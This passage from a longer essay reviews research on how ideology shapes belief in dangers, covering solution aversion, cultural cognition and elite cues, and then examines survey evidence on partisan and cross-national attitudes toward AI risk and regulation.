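The scale may exaggerate the link because four of its six statements mention the environment or sustainability. One is that preserving the free market matters more than local environmental concerns, and anyone who agrees with it is already expressing a view relevant to climate policy.

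Research on COVID-19 shows a similar pattern. *Give me liberty or give me COVID‐19* (Peng, 2022) reports two surveys in which libertarianism and the rejection of social equality were linked to lower concern about the virus. Both links largely remained when Peng accounted for trust in science, so distrust of scientists is probably not the only reason for them. Right-wing authoritarianism, a preference for obedience and convention, was also linked to lower concern, but Peng warned that its overlap with the other ideologies might have distorted that result.

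Ideology can also increase support for a remedy. A later study by Peng linked left-wing authoritarianism (roughly, a readiness to use force for left-wing aims) to support for punishing people who refused the vaccine, according to PsyPost's *Left-wing authoritarianism predicts stronger support for punitive policies against unvaccinated Americans*.

People do not always act on their opinions about a danger. In the American survey in *A Relational Identity-Based Solution to Group Polarization*, Republicans saw less risk from COVID-19 than Democrats did and were less supportive of restrictions. But once the researchers controlled for demographics, knowledge of the virus and trust in science, party made no significant difference to whether people intended to keep their distance from others or wear masks. Some Republicans may therefore have worn masks even though they opposed mask mandates.

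The climate surveys, like Peng's, cannot show which opinion came first. Learning about climate change may weaken people's belief in free markets, or both opinions could come from parents, friends or news channels.

### Cultural cognition

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, proposed that people fit their factual beliefs to the values of the groups they belong to. His theory, called cultural cognition, builds on work by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. It places people's values on two scales. One runs from hierarchy, in which rights and duties depend on rank, to equality. The other runs from individualism to communitarianism, in which the group's needs come first. Hierarchical individualists tend to hear a warning about industrial pollution as an attack on business and the people who run it, and so to doubt it. Egalitarian communitarians already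 suspect business of causing inequality and readily accept the warning.

Kahan argues that this can make sense for each person. One voter's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but he may lose his friends' respect because of it. He therefore has more to gain from agreeing with them than from being right. If everyone reasons this way, the country may fail to act on a real danger.

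In the best-known test of the theory, published in 2012, Kahan and colleagues measured the scientific knowledge and numerical skill of 1,540 American adults. The cultural groups disagreed more about climate change at higher scores, though they should have disagreed less if the cause was a lack of knowledge. Hierarchical individualists with the highest scores were less worried than those with low scores, while egalitarian communitarians were worried at every level. Kahan concluded that people with more skill use it to defend their group's position.

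In a later experiment by Kahan and colleagues, people in the United States and England read an article calling for either tighter limits on emissions or research into geoengineering, and then judged the same scientific study on climate change. The cultural groups disagreed less about the study when they had read about geoengineering, so the proposed remedy seems to have affected how people judged the evidence.

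British data only partly fit the theory. Bretter and Schulz predicted that egalitarian communitarians would like command-and-control measures best, because they care less about individual freedom. But this group liked those measures least, giving them an average score of 4.51, compared with 5.00 for information rules. Hierarchical individualists preferred voluntary measures (4.09) to command and control (3.27), as predicted.

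The same scores give a rough idea of how much coercion matters. Egalitarian communitarians scored 1.24 points higher than hierarchical individualists on command-and-control measures and 0.75 points higher on voluntary ones, so the gap was about two-fifths smaller for voluntary measures. If hierarchical individualists objected only to coercion, it should have almost disappeared. Something else, perhaps a lower estimate of the danger, must account for the remaining gap.

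### Changing the remedy and keeping the danger

In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) tested whether disliking a remedy makes people believe less in the danger. Three of their four studies were experiments, on climate change, air pollution and crime, with 120 to 188 participants each, according to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*.

In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees during the 21st century. Some then read about a regulatory remedy, such as a tax on carbon emissions, and others about a free-market remedy, such as innovation in green technology. Among Republicans, 55% of those who read about the free-market remedy believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the forecast, compared with 22% of those who read about regulation. Democrats' answers did not depend on the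 remedy.

This result counts against the idea that Republicans simply know less about the climate or care less about it, since neither their knowledge nor their concern would depend on which remedy was proposed. It also fits the researchers' wider claim that people deny a problem when its best-known solution threatens their values. But Democrats probably had no strong objection to green technology, so the experiment could not show whether they would react the same way to a remedy they disliked.

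The crime experiment concerned violent break-ins and divided participants by their views on gun control. When the proposed remedy was looser gun laws, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen. Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) describes the same result from the other direction, reporting that liberals were much more worried about intruders after reading that gun control would reduce the violence than after reading that it would increase it. Liberals and conservatives can therefore both show solution aversion, but two experiments on different subjects can't show which group is more prone to it.

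The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. If the smallest sample, 120 people, was divided evenly by party and remedy, each percentage would describe 30 people. The margin of error on the 33-point gap would be about 23 points, so the real gap could be anywhere from 10 to 56 points. Small experiments also tend to produce inflated estimates. With groups of 30, a gap must reach roughly 25 points to be statistically significant. If the true gap were 10 points, researchers would usually miss it, and those who detected it would report a figure more than double the true one. Campbell and Kay wanted further research with larger samples.

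Some respondents may also have used the question to express an opinion about policy. A Republican who has just read about a carbon tax might give a low figure for warming because he opposes the tax, but a higher one if a friend offered him a bet. The low figure would reflect his view of the remedy and be only weak evidence of his estimate of the danger.

Chu, Yang and Liu (2021), in *Not My Pandemic*, tested the same idea with COVID-19. In September 2020 they recruited 611 Americans, about half Republicans and half Democrats, and analysed the answers of the 438 who finished the survey and passed its attention checks. Each participant watched a one-minute video that emphasised either strict government policy or market competition. Both videos ended with the same expert forecasts of 280,000 deaths by the end of the year if people followed public health guidelines and 480,000 if they did not.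 Participants then gave their own estimates for both cases.

The results partly support solution aversion. After the market video, conservatives gave higher estimates only for the case in which people followed the guidelines, and strong supporters of free markets did so only for the case in which people did not. A strong and general tendency should have raised estimates in both cases for both groups.

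Liberals' estimates of the danger did not depend on the video, but they were less willing to support emergency authorisation of vaccines after watching the market version. Perhaps they saw quick approval as a way of relaxing government control, or distrusted the approval process in the weeks before a presidential election. The formula predicts this kind of change in support for a remedy without a change in perceived danger.

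### Larger studies and smaller effects

In *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024) looked for motivated reasoning in a much larger sample and did not find it. Their study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before they collected any data. The journal therefore could not reject the paper for disappointing results, and the researchers could not quietly change their hypotheses to fit them.

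One experiment involved 4,000 American adults and a $20 donation to fight climate change. Some participants could cancel the donation and keep the money, and about 41% did so. Others could only choose which of two climate charities received it. Participants then guessed how many climate scientists out of 100 doubted that humans were the main cause of global warming, and they earned money for accurate guesses. The researchers expected participants who could take the $20 to overestimate this number, because a less certain danger would excuse their selfishness.

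Those people gave a slightly lower average, 33 scientists compared with 36. The difference could be due to chance, as the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 points lower to 0.8 points higher. Any self-serving exaggeration was therefore probably less than one scientist in 100.

Two further comparisons gave similar results. When participants had to choose between an accurate video about climate change and one that played it down, about half chose the misleading video, with no significant difference between those who could take the money and those who could not. Knowing in advance that a misleading video was available as an excuse also did not significantly increase the share of people who took the money (about 44%, compared with 41% of those who did not know).

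The study is strong evidence against one kind of motivated reasoning, in which people deny climate change to feel better about a selfish act. It does not test solution aversion, because no participant read about a remedy that conflicted with their politics. Someone who has long opposed regulation has more at stake in a debate about carbon taxes than in a decision about $20. Paying for accuracy may also have made participants more careful than they would be in an ordinary survey, where they lose no money by giving a politically convenient answer.

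A larger experiment casts doubt on how far any message can change opinions. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none of the ten increased donations to environmental causes. The effects differed little by party, although several theories predict that a message designed for conservatives will work best on conservatives. ScienceUpFirst's piece of the same title describes two of the more successful messages. One stressed the scientific consensus and warned readers about fake debates, and the other called for protecting the purity of American land.

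The megastudy does not settle whether solution aversion is real. A summary of *A registered report megastudy* mentions messages about scientific consensus, purity, human warmth, preserving the American way of life and the gains from acting. All of these give people a new reason to care about the climate without changing the proposed remedy. Campbell and Kay are among the co-authors, so another of the ten messages may well have proposed a free-market remedy. Even if it did, the general finding that party made little difference would not show how Republicans responded to that message.

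Earlier researchers had reported that conservatives became more pro-environmental when environmental appeals invoked conservative values such as patriotism. According to FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, Voit and colleagues repeated the test in two studies in 2026 and found that such appeals did not narrow the divide between liberals and conservatives. These appeals offer a new reason to act but not a new remedy, and a conservative who dislikes carbon taxes may dislike them just as much when a campaigner calls them patriotic.

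Climate Advocacy Lab's *Insights from 76 climate persuasion tests* estimates that, on average, a climate message changes one mind for every 43 people who see it, an effect of about 2 percentage points. It suggests that free-market policies and conservative messengers may work better on conservatives, but the data are limited. Taken together, the experiments suggest that a remedy can probably affect belief in a danger, but that describing a more attractive remedy probably wouldn't be enough to make most conservatives accept a scientific forecast.

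### Following party leaders

Elite cues offer another explanation for the gap between the parties. Most people lack the time or training to check a vaccine trial, so they rely on a party leader who seems to share their values. If the leaders disagree, their followers will too, even when the followers have no strong views about the remedy.

*Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports an experiment that tested this explanation. American adults read accurate information about a new vaccine, misinformation about it, or the misinformation followed by a correction from either Democratic or Republican leaders. Misinformation made people think the vaccine was more harmful, and the effect did not differ significantly between the parties. For both Democrats and Republicans, corrections reduced the perceived harm only when they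 came from leaders of the reader's own party.

Voters in both parties responded similarly to misinformation, which counts against the idea that one party's voters are generally more gullible. The preprint attributes the growing divide over vaccines mostly to years of different messages from party leaders. That is plausible, but an experiment with a single message cannot measure the effect of years of them. The experiment also doesn't show why people ignored the other party's leaders. They may have disliked agreeing with an opponent, or thought the opponent less likely to tell the truth.

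Solution aversion and elite cues can work together. Party leaders often choose their position because their supporters dislike a remedy, and supporters then doubt the danger because their leaders do. But the two explanations suggest different responses. If people doubt the danger because they dislike regulation, a government that wants to reduce the danger should look for another remedy. If they are following their leaders' views, the same remedy might succeed once a leader they trust endorses it.

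### Disagreement without motivated reasoning

People who want only the truth can read the same evidence and still end up further apart. The psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have criticised many studies of politically motivated reasoning on these grounds. Republicans and Democrats differ in their loyalties, but also in what they already believe and which sources they trust. A Republican who rejects a report on climate change may want it to be false, but he may also have read many articles that contradict it and reasonably concluded that one more report was not enough to change his mind. Stoetzer and Zimmermann make a similar criticism of research on party and climate denial. Researchers cannot assign people to a party at random, so they struggle to separate the effect of loyalty from that of other differences between the parties' supporters.

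Campbell and Kay's climate experiment is better protected against this objection than most. They varied the remedy, which a researcher can assign at random, so Republicans in both groups should have started with similar beliefs on average. But the remedy may have told readers something about the source. Bayes' rule shows how much this could matter:

new odds = old odds × *P*(report if true) / *P*(report if false)

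Suppose, with invented figures, that a Republican thinks there is a 30% chance that warming will reach the forecast level. He reads the forecast beside a plan for green innovation and sees no political reason for the writer to exaggerate. He thinks such a writer would publish the forecast 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. His odds rise from 0.43 to 1.71, a probability of 63%.

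Now he reads the same forecast beside a plan for a carbon tax. He suspects that the writer wants the tax regardless, and would publish the forecast 80% of the time if it were true and 70% of the time if it were false. His odds that the forecast is true rise only to 0.49, a probability of 33%. His answers for the two remedies differ by 30 points, close to the gap that Campbell and Kay found, although he has not interpreted the evidence to suit his wishes. A Democrat who trusted both writers equally would give the same answer both times.

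Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling readers that a computer had chosen the remedy at random. Readers could then infer nothing about the forecaster from the remedy. If Republicans still found the forecast less credible when it was paired with a carbon tax, distrust of the forecaster could not be the reason.

In three studies published in 2021, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand found that political identity affected how people judged evidence, even after accounting for their earlier factual beliefs. They found no sign that this effect was stronger in more sophisticated thinkers, who instead relied more heavily on what they already believed. This weakens Kahan's interpretation of his 2012 survey, because the best-informed people may have disagreed more because they used their existing knowledge more consistently, not because they tried harder to defend their group.

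The rival explanation also doesn't say why someone would distrust every scientist who favours regulation. The reason may be that the person dislikes regulation. In another of Kahan's experiments, people were more willing to call a scientist an expert when the scientist agreed with their own cultural group. Motivated reasoning may therefore affect whom people trust, and they can then reason quite carefully from bad sources. A fair test would have to record how people choose their sources over several years, which one-off surveys cannot do.

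### What the origin of a belief shows about its truth

Suppose a man doubts a warming forecast only because he hates taxes. Concluding from this that his doubt is mistaken would be the genetic fallacy, since the cause of a view does not settle whether it is correct. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake biting its tail. The structure was essentially correct, and chemists accept it because of later experiments.

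A debunking argument has the more modest conclusion that someone has no good reason for a belief. The philosopher Guy Kahane set out its usual form in 2011. The first premise is that a certain process explains why the person holds the belief, and the second is that this process does not track the truth. If both are correct, the belief is unjustified, though it may still be true by luck. In the taxpayer's case, hatred of taxes explains his doubt but has nothing to do with how the atmosphere responds to carbon dioxide. He should therefore give up his confidence in the doubt unless he has other support for it.

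The argument fails when the process that produced the belief tracks the truth. A nurse may worry about epidemics because she spent a year treating COVID-19 patients. Her experience explains her belief, but she also learned something about epidemics from it. The argument also fails when the person has independent evidence. If the taxpayer can point to a real error in the forecast, his critics have to address it whatever his motives are.

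Debunking arguments are harder to use against a group. In Campbell and Kay's climate experiment, 78% of Republicans doubted the forecast when the remedy was regulation, and 45% doubted it when the remedy was the free market. At face value, the change of remedy explains a net 33 of those 78 percentage points, or about two-fifths of the doubt. Nobody can tell from these percentages which individuals doubted the forecast because of the remedy. A critic who dismissed every Republican's doubt as solution aversion would be wrong about many of them.

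A difference between Republicans' answers under two proposed remedies also doesn't show which answer is distorted. The prospect of regulation may have made them too sceptical of the danger, or the prospect of a free-market remedy may have made them too willing to believe in it. The same uncertainty applies to people who want restraint, because someone who already favours strict control of large companies has a reason to welcome news of a danger that only strict control could prevent.

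A simple test is to ask whether a person would keep a belief if the remedy changed and the evidence stayed the same. For example, a free-market voter might doubt that the planet will warm by 3.2 degrees. If he finds the forecast more convincing when he is told that the best way to prevent the warming is to abolish most of the rules that delay new nuclear power stations, part of his earlier doubt came from disliking the old remedy. He should then reconsider the forecast without regard to any remedy.

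The same question applies to a campaigner who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% and wants the state to break up the largest technology companies. Suppose the only effective protection were to give one of those companies a permanent monopoly on advanced AI. If she then began to find the arguments for that risk speculative, her 10% would have rested partly on liking the remedy. If she still said 10%, that would suggest her estimate didn't depend on liking the remedy, whether she considered the monopoly terrible but possibly justified or too terrible to accept.

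People cannot reliably judge whether their opinion of a remedy affects their estimate of the danger. Someone who reasons towards a convenient conclusion about the climate can do the same about their own fairness, and will probably decide that they are unbiased. Experiments avoid this problem by showing different remedies to different people, but they measure only how groups respond on average. People can check themselves better by writing down an estimate of the danger before learning which remedies have been proposed, though it is usually too late to do this for climate change and AI because most people already know some of the proposed remedies.

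A person whose view of the danger stays the same whatever the remedy can still be wrong. Someone who has misread a temperature record, for example, will make the same mistake whether the proposed remedy is a tax, a nuclear power station or nothing.

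## Does ideology predict attitudes to AI risk? Evidence from surveys

People who believe strongly in free markets are much less likely to support climate policies, but left-right ideology predicts opinions about AI less strongly. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries and found that ideology made little difference to the kind of AI rules people wanted. Their views on how dangerous AI is mattered more. In American polls, too, Democrats and Republicans mostly agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about whether it is developing too fast and whether to work with other countries on it.

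### A seven-country experiment

Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features the researchers vary at random. In December 2025 each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. One pair looked like this:

| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
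| Who develops the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Level | National | International |

Someone who chooses Proposal 1 may want safety, trust governments more than companies, or prefer national rules, and we can't tell which from a single answer. But across 128,151 pairs, safety proposals had each version of the other two features about equally often, so if people chose them more often than proposals with other purposes, the purpose must be the reason.

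Over all seven countries, the percentage of comparisons that a proposal won was roughly

43.7 + 12.5*s* − 2.9*f* + 2.9*i*

where *s* is 1 if the purpose is safety and 0 if it is innovation, *f* is 1 if technology firms develop the rules and 0 if governments do, and *i* is 1 for international rules and 0 for national ones. Against rivals of every kind, proposals like the first therefore won about 56% of the time and proposals like the second about 44%. The most popular combination was international safety rules developed by governments, at 59%. National innovation rules developed by firms came last, at 41%. The purpose of the rules mattered about four times as much as who developed them or where they applied.

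To measure ideology, Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether incomes should be more equal, whether business should be in public or private hands, and whether governments should provide for everyone. People on the left preferred government rules only modestly more than people on the right did, although the researchers had expected them to have a stronger preference. They also asked how far people agreed that AI requires regulation. The average answer was 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and answers were almost uncorrelated with ideology (a correlation of 0.02). People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.6 points higher than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity, after adjusting for age, income and other factors.

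These results suggest that belief in the danger, *p* in the formula for supporting a measure, explains more of the disagreement about AI rules than general views about markets do. They don't show that ideology is irrelevant. Both proposals in every pair were regulations, so a libertarian who wanted neither still had to pick one. The ideology results also combine seven countries, so opposite patterns in different countries could cancel out. The experiment also didn't mention extinction, so a respondent who chose "safety" may have been thinking about losing a job or a wrongful arrest.

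Attitudes to international cooperation mattered more than whether respondents were on the left or right. Respondents who agreed that their country should work with others on global problems, even if it loses some sovereignty, preferred international AI rules to national ones. Those who disagreed had almost no preference. This is unsurprising because the two questions are so similar, and we would expect people who accept a loss of sovereignty in general to accept it for AI.

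The differences between countries were larger. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a proposal's chance of winning. An asterisk marks a result that is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
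| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4* |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0* | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0* | +1.6* | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3* | +10.5 | −4.0 |

Lundgren and Tallberg describe the preference for safety as common to all seven countries, but in China and India it was small and fell just short of statistical significance. China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, were the only countries where people did not favour international rules. Concern about relative gains would explain this, since the leaders have the most to lose from common limits. But it would not explain why the preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, where a nationalist should care most about keeping control. Perhaps people see more clearly in this case that national rules cannot protect a country from foreign weapons.

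Attitudes also varied with social position. Respondents with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs had an 8.5-point weaker preference for safety than respondents with none of these, and an 8.6-point stronger preference for government over company rules. Most legislators and executives resemble the first group, so they may care less about safety than the voters and customers they answer to.

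### American polls, question by question

Most Americans in both parties think AI is dangerous, and the gap between the parties is small. In April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. Such a threat could include mass unemployment or the loss of human skills as well as extinction.

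The parties differed more on regulation, with 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanting the government to regulate AI strictly. Eichen and colleagues nevertheless describe the parties as agreeing, partly because party made no significant difference after adjustment for ideology, race, education, income, gender and age. But Republicans are more conservative than Democrats on average, and adjusting for ideology removes this part of the difference between them. The result therefore shows that party loyalty added little to ideology and the other factors, but not how much ideology itself mattered.

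The partisan gap can almost disappear when a question is about priorities. In May, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters whether AI regulation should put the public interest or innovation first, and 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose the public interest. If about 400 respondents came from each party, the margin of error on that 6-point gap would be at least 5.5 points, so the true gap could be close to zero. However, hardly anyone calls the public interest unimportant, and a voter who thinks innovation serves the public could choose either answer.

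The parties differ more over the pace of AI development. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked Americans in September 2026 whether AI was developing too fast. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64% said yes, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. By then Donald Trump had publicly opposed a slowdown. Some Republicans may have taken their answer from him, as people often do from leaders they trust, but about half disagreed with him.

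Very few people in either party share the accelerationists' view that AI development is too slow, and the 8% who do must include some who simply want better products or medicines. Most Democrats and most Republicans also said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. If accelerationism influences policy, it does so through donors, officials and executives, since few voters support it.

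When polls mention China, the answers depend on the alternative offered. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, including majorities in every group, though conservatives and Republicans were more likely than liberals and Democrats to choose rapid development. In the AP-NORC poll, nearly half of Americans called competing with China highly important, with Republicans more likely than Democrats to say so. Together, the polls suggest that many people want to compete with China but put safety first when they have to choose.

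International cooperation is one of the issues on which the parties differ most. In its May 2026 poll, Fox News found voters almost evenly divided between coordinating AI rules with other countries (51%) and acting independently (49%). Six in ten Democrats preferred coordination, while six in ten Republicans preferred acting alone. This is consistent with Lundgren and Tallberg, who found that Americans overall had no clear preference between national and international rules. Their average was nearly zero, probably because two large groups with opposing views offset each other.

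Age differences are much less consistent. Voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to choose caution in the December Fox News poll, but less likely to consider AI regulation urgent in the May one (69% compared with 84%). In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 expressed more concern about the pace of AI than people over 60. Young people may want AI to slow down without expecting much from regulation, or the questions may bring different worries to mind. A single poll can therefore misrepresent a group's views on "AI safety".

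### Which polls to discount

Some of the highest figures come from organisations with a position to promote. The AI Policy Institute (2026), which favours binding oversight of advanced AI, reported in *The AI Safety Majority* that 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. It surveyed 1,007 people in June 2026 and published the full wording of its questions.

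The off-switch question asked people whether they agreed with a statement. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, especially if they haven't thought about the subject. The question also left out any drawbacks. A voter might want an off switch but change her mind if it meant that a hospital's AI system could go down without warning, or that officials could turn off a service she relied on. When the AI Policy Institute asked people whether they agreed with three statements about control, more than 80% agreed with each. Support in its eight other questions about federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78%.

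That 19-point range is wider than the largest gap between the parties in the same survey, which was 11 points. Changing the alternatives offered had a similar effect. When the only alternative was a local data centre with no AI rules, 57% of voters wanted to ban data centres from their area. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with safety, security and job protections.

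The wording can also favour one side of a choice. In one question, mandatory standards were presented as a way to prevent AI from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control, while the alternative was no regulation, with all responsibility for illegal activity placed on users. Respondents preferred standards by 78% to 8%. A company that opposed regulation could get a different result by describing the same standards as paperwork that delays new medicines and helps China. Neither result would be good evidence of how voters would react to a real bill after hearing from both sides.

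Sampling is another reason for caution. The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, and these volunteers may be more comfortable with technology or more interested in politics than other people. Weighting the answers by age, education and past vote corrects for some of these differences, but not for those the survey did not measure. The reported margin of error of 4.2 points covers only chance variation. Lundgren and Tallberg also used online panels, and about four in ten of their respondents failed a demanding attention check. The results were slightly stronger among those who passed, so careless answers probably made the preference for safety look weaker than it was.

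A leading question distorts the level of support more than the difference between parties, because Democrats and Republicans both read the same wording. But when support is very high, the parties have little room to differ. If two equally large parties average 86% support, the gap between them cannot exceed 28 points, because neither can go above 100%, whereas at an average of 50% the gap could reach 100 points. The small party gaps on popular safeguards are therefore weaker evidence of agreement than a small gap would be on a question with support near 50%.

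The table brings together the party gaps. Figures with "about" come from descriptions such as "six in ten".

| Question | Source and date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 60% | 53% | Democrats +7 |
| The government should regulate AI strictly | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 66% | 54% | Democrats +12 |
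| Put the public interest before innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | Democrats +6 |
| Coordinate with other countries | Fox News, May 2026 | about 60% | about 40% | Democrats +20 |
| Mandatory standards, not no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 82% | 77% | Democrats +5 |
| Export controls on AI | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 61% | 72% | Republicans +11 |
| AI is developing too fast | Los Angeles Times, September 2026 | about 75% | about 50% | Democrats +25 |

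Republicans support some restrictions more than Democrats do. They are more willing to restrict exports, and the AI Policy Institute also found them more supportive of national-security tests for the most capable models (65% compared with 56%). Democrats are more willing to coordinate with foreign governments. Nationalism would explain both differences, while a general dislike of regulation would not explain Republicans' greater support for export controls.

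### Is the gap widening?

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, so its surveys can show a trend that the table cannot, because the table's rows cover different questions. In 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats said they were more concerned. By 2025, the figures were 50% and 51%. The 14-point gap disappeared because concern rose much faster among Democrats.

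The partisan gap may since have reversed, with Democrats now more concerned than Republicans. When the AI Policy Institute asked a similar question in June 2026, 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. Its wording and panel differed from Pew's, so part of the change may be due to method.

The December 2025 Fox News poll found a similar pattern. The share of voters extremely or very worried about AI rose 7 points in two years, to 63%. It rose 10 points among Democrats and 11 among independents, so it must have risen much less among Republicans. If Democrats and Republicans each made up 42% of voters and independents 16%, the Republican increase would have been only 2 or 3 points.

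The gap in worry about AI changed direction between 2021 and 2026, so settled ideology explains it poorly. If conservative values made people worry about AI in 2021, they should have done so in 2026 too. Politics changed more than values did over this period, as a Republican administration that promoted AI took office and well-known technology executives moved closer to it. This may have made Republicans less suspicious of the industry and Democrats more suspicious.

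Opinions of the companies fit this account. Axios reports that OpenAI's reputation score in the Axios Harris Poll was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, but 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic, which had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, had a gap of only 1 point. A general Republican liking for business or new technology should have benefited both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the difference suggests that people judged the companies partly by their relations with the administration. But a company's reputation is a poor measure of beliefs about risk, since someone can admire OpenAI and still think its models are dangerous.

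Researchers have also found political divisions in beliefs about AI's economic effects. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in which Sophie Borwein and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. They used latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people who give similar answers, and found four belief systems. These ranged from expecting AI to assist workers and lower prices to expecting companies to replace workers and harm consumers.

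Optimists favoured retraining and education to help workers adapt, while those who felt threatened favoured rules to delay or prevent job losses. These beliefs correlated with party preferences, and Dolan describes opinion as becoming polarised, though a single survey cannot show whether a division is growing. The survey concerned jobs and prices rather than catastrophe, but it does show how a partisan conflict over AI safety might develop. If one party comes to stand for protecting jobs from AI and the other for economic growth, voters may also adopt their party's view of AI's other dangers.

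The evidence for a widening partisan gap is therefore fairly good for general worry about AI and for opinions of AI companies. It is much weaker for safeguards against the worst dangers. Majorities in both parties still supported these safeguards in mid-2026.

### Values that party labels miss

People in the same party can hold quite different values. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) measured four in a spring 2021 survey of 3,524 American adults: general aversion to risk, scepticism about technology, and individualism and egalitarianism, the last two taken from Kahan's theory of cultural cognition.

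They then calculated how much of the variation in people's opinions a statistical model could explain with and without a direct effect of these values. Including the direct effect raised the share explained from 8% to 20% for support for government regulation of AI, which still left four-fifths of the variation unexplained. The share rose from 9% to 24% for support for "careful management", which didn't specify who would do the managing. It hardly changed for support for using AI, from 46% to 47%, because the model already included how much people expected AI to benefit them and society.

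Conservatives expected less benefit from AI than liberals did and were less keen on its use, but they were also less supportive of government regulation. Weighing costs and benefits alone would lead people who see little good in a technology to accept more limits on it. Conservatives may have disliked regulation itself or distrusted whoever would apply it, as the engineer did with the government audit. The public as a whole also favored careful management more than government regulation.

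Support also depended on what AI was used for. Older and more conservative people were less supportive of AI in general but more supportive of its use in crime prediction and autonomous weapons. Egalitarians, who tend to be suspicious of new technologies, were more favourable to AI than others. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians expected automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. The survey took place before the release of ChatGPT, when many people knew little about AI, so some of these patterns may have changed.

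Lundgren and Tallberg found almost no relationship between ideology and support for regulation, but their result and that of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues can both be right. Lundgren and Tallberg did not specify who should regulate AI, while O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked specifically about the government. An American conservative could agree that AI needs rules but object to federal officials writing them.

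Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, measured British respondents' economic and social views separately. They divided respondents into thirds on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian, then compared the thirds at each end. The term "libertarian" can mislead American readers here. The social scale covers subjects such as obedience, punishment and censorship, so a libertarian on it has liberal social views but may well favour high taxes and a large state.

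Respondents rated the benefits of eight uses of AI and their concerns about each, and the researchers subtracted concern from benefit to give a score between −3 and +3. Social views mattered most for uses that give the state power over people. Police facial recognition scored 1.6 among authoritarians and 0.7 among libertarians, while using AI to decide who qualifies for welfare scored 0.2 among authoritarians and −0.5 among libertarians. Driverless cars scored lower among authoritarians (−0.9) than among libertarians (−0.4). People on the right were more favourable than people on the left to almost every use, and the gaps were again widest for welfare and policing.

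Opinions on regulation were much closer together. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 76% of people on the left and 70% on the right chose laws that ban some uses and guide the rest, as did 77% of libertarians and 67% of authoritarians. Some of these gaps remained statistically significant after adjusting for other factors, but income and digital skills were more strongly related to people's answers. Sippy and colleagues conclude that support for regulation crosses political divides, but this is hard to judge because the question asked about comfort rather than support. A free-market voter might feel more comfortable with a law and still oppose it as too expensive. An authoritarian who is already comfortable with police use of AI has less reason to choose any safeguard, even if she would not mind having one.

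### Hawks, doves and military AI

Nationalist commitments should show most clearly in attitudes to military uses of AI. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries for *Beyond Killer Robots* in January 2026. They asked about six uses that differed in whether the AI took part in killing and how autonomously it acted, from advising officers to using lethal force without human control.

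Hawkish respondents, who are more willing to use military force in international disputes, supported military AI more than doves did. Hawkishness was the second-strongest predictor of support, after the belief that AI in general is beneficial. The strength of that belief as a predictor suggests that many people judge military AI partly by their experience of everyday tools such as chatbots. Support was also higher among Europeans who distrusted Russia and among Americans and Britons who trusted the United States.

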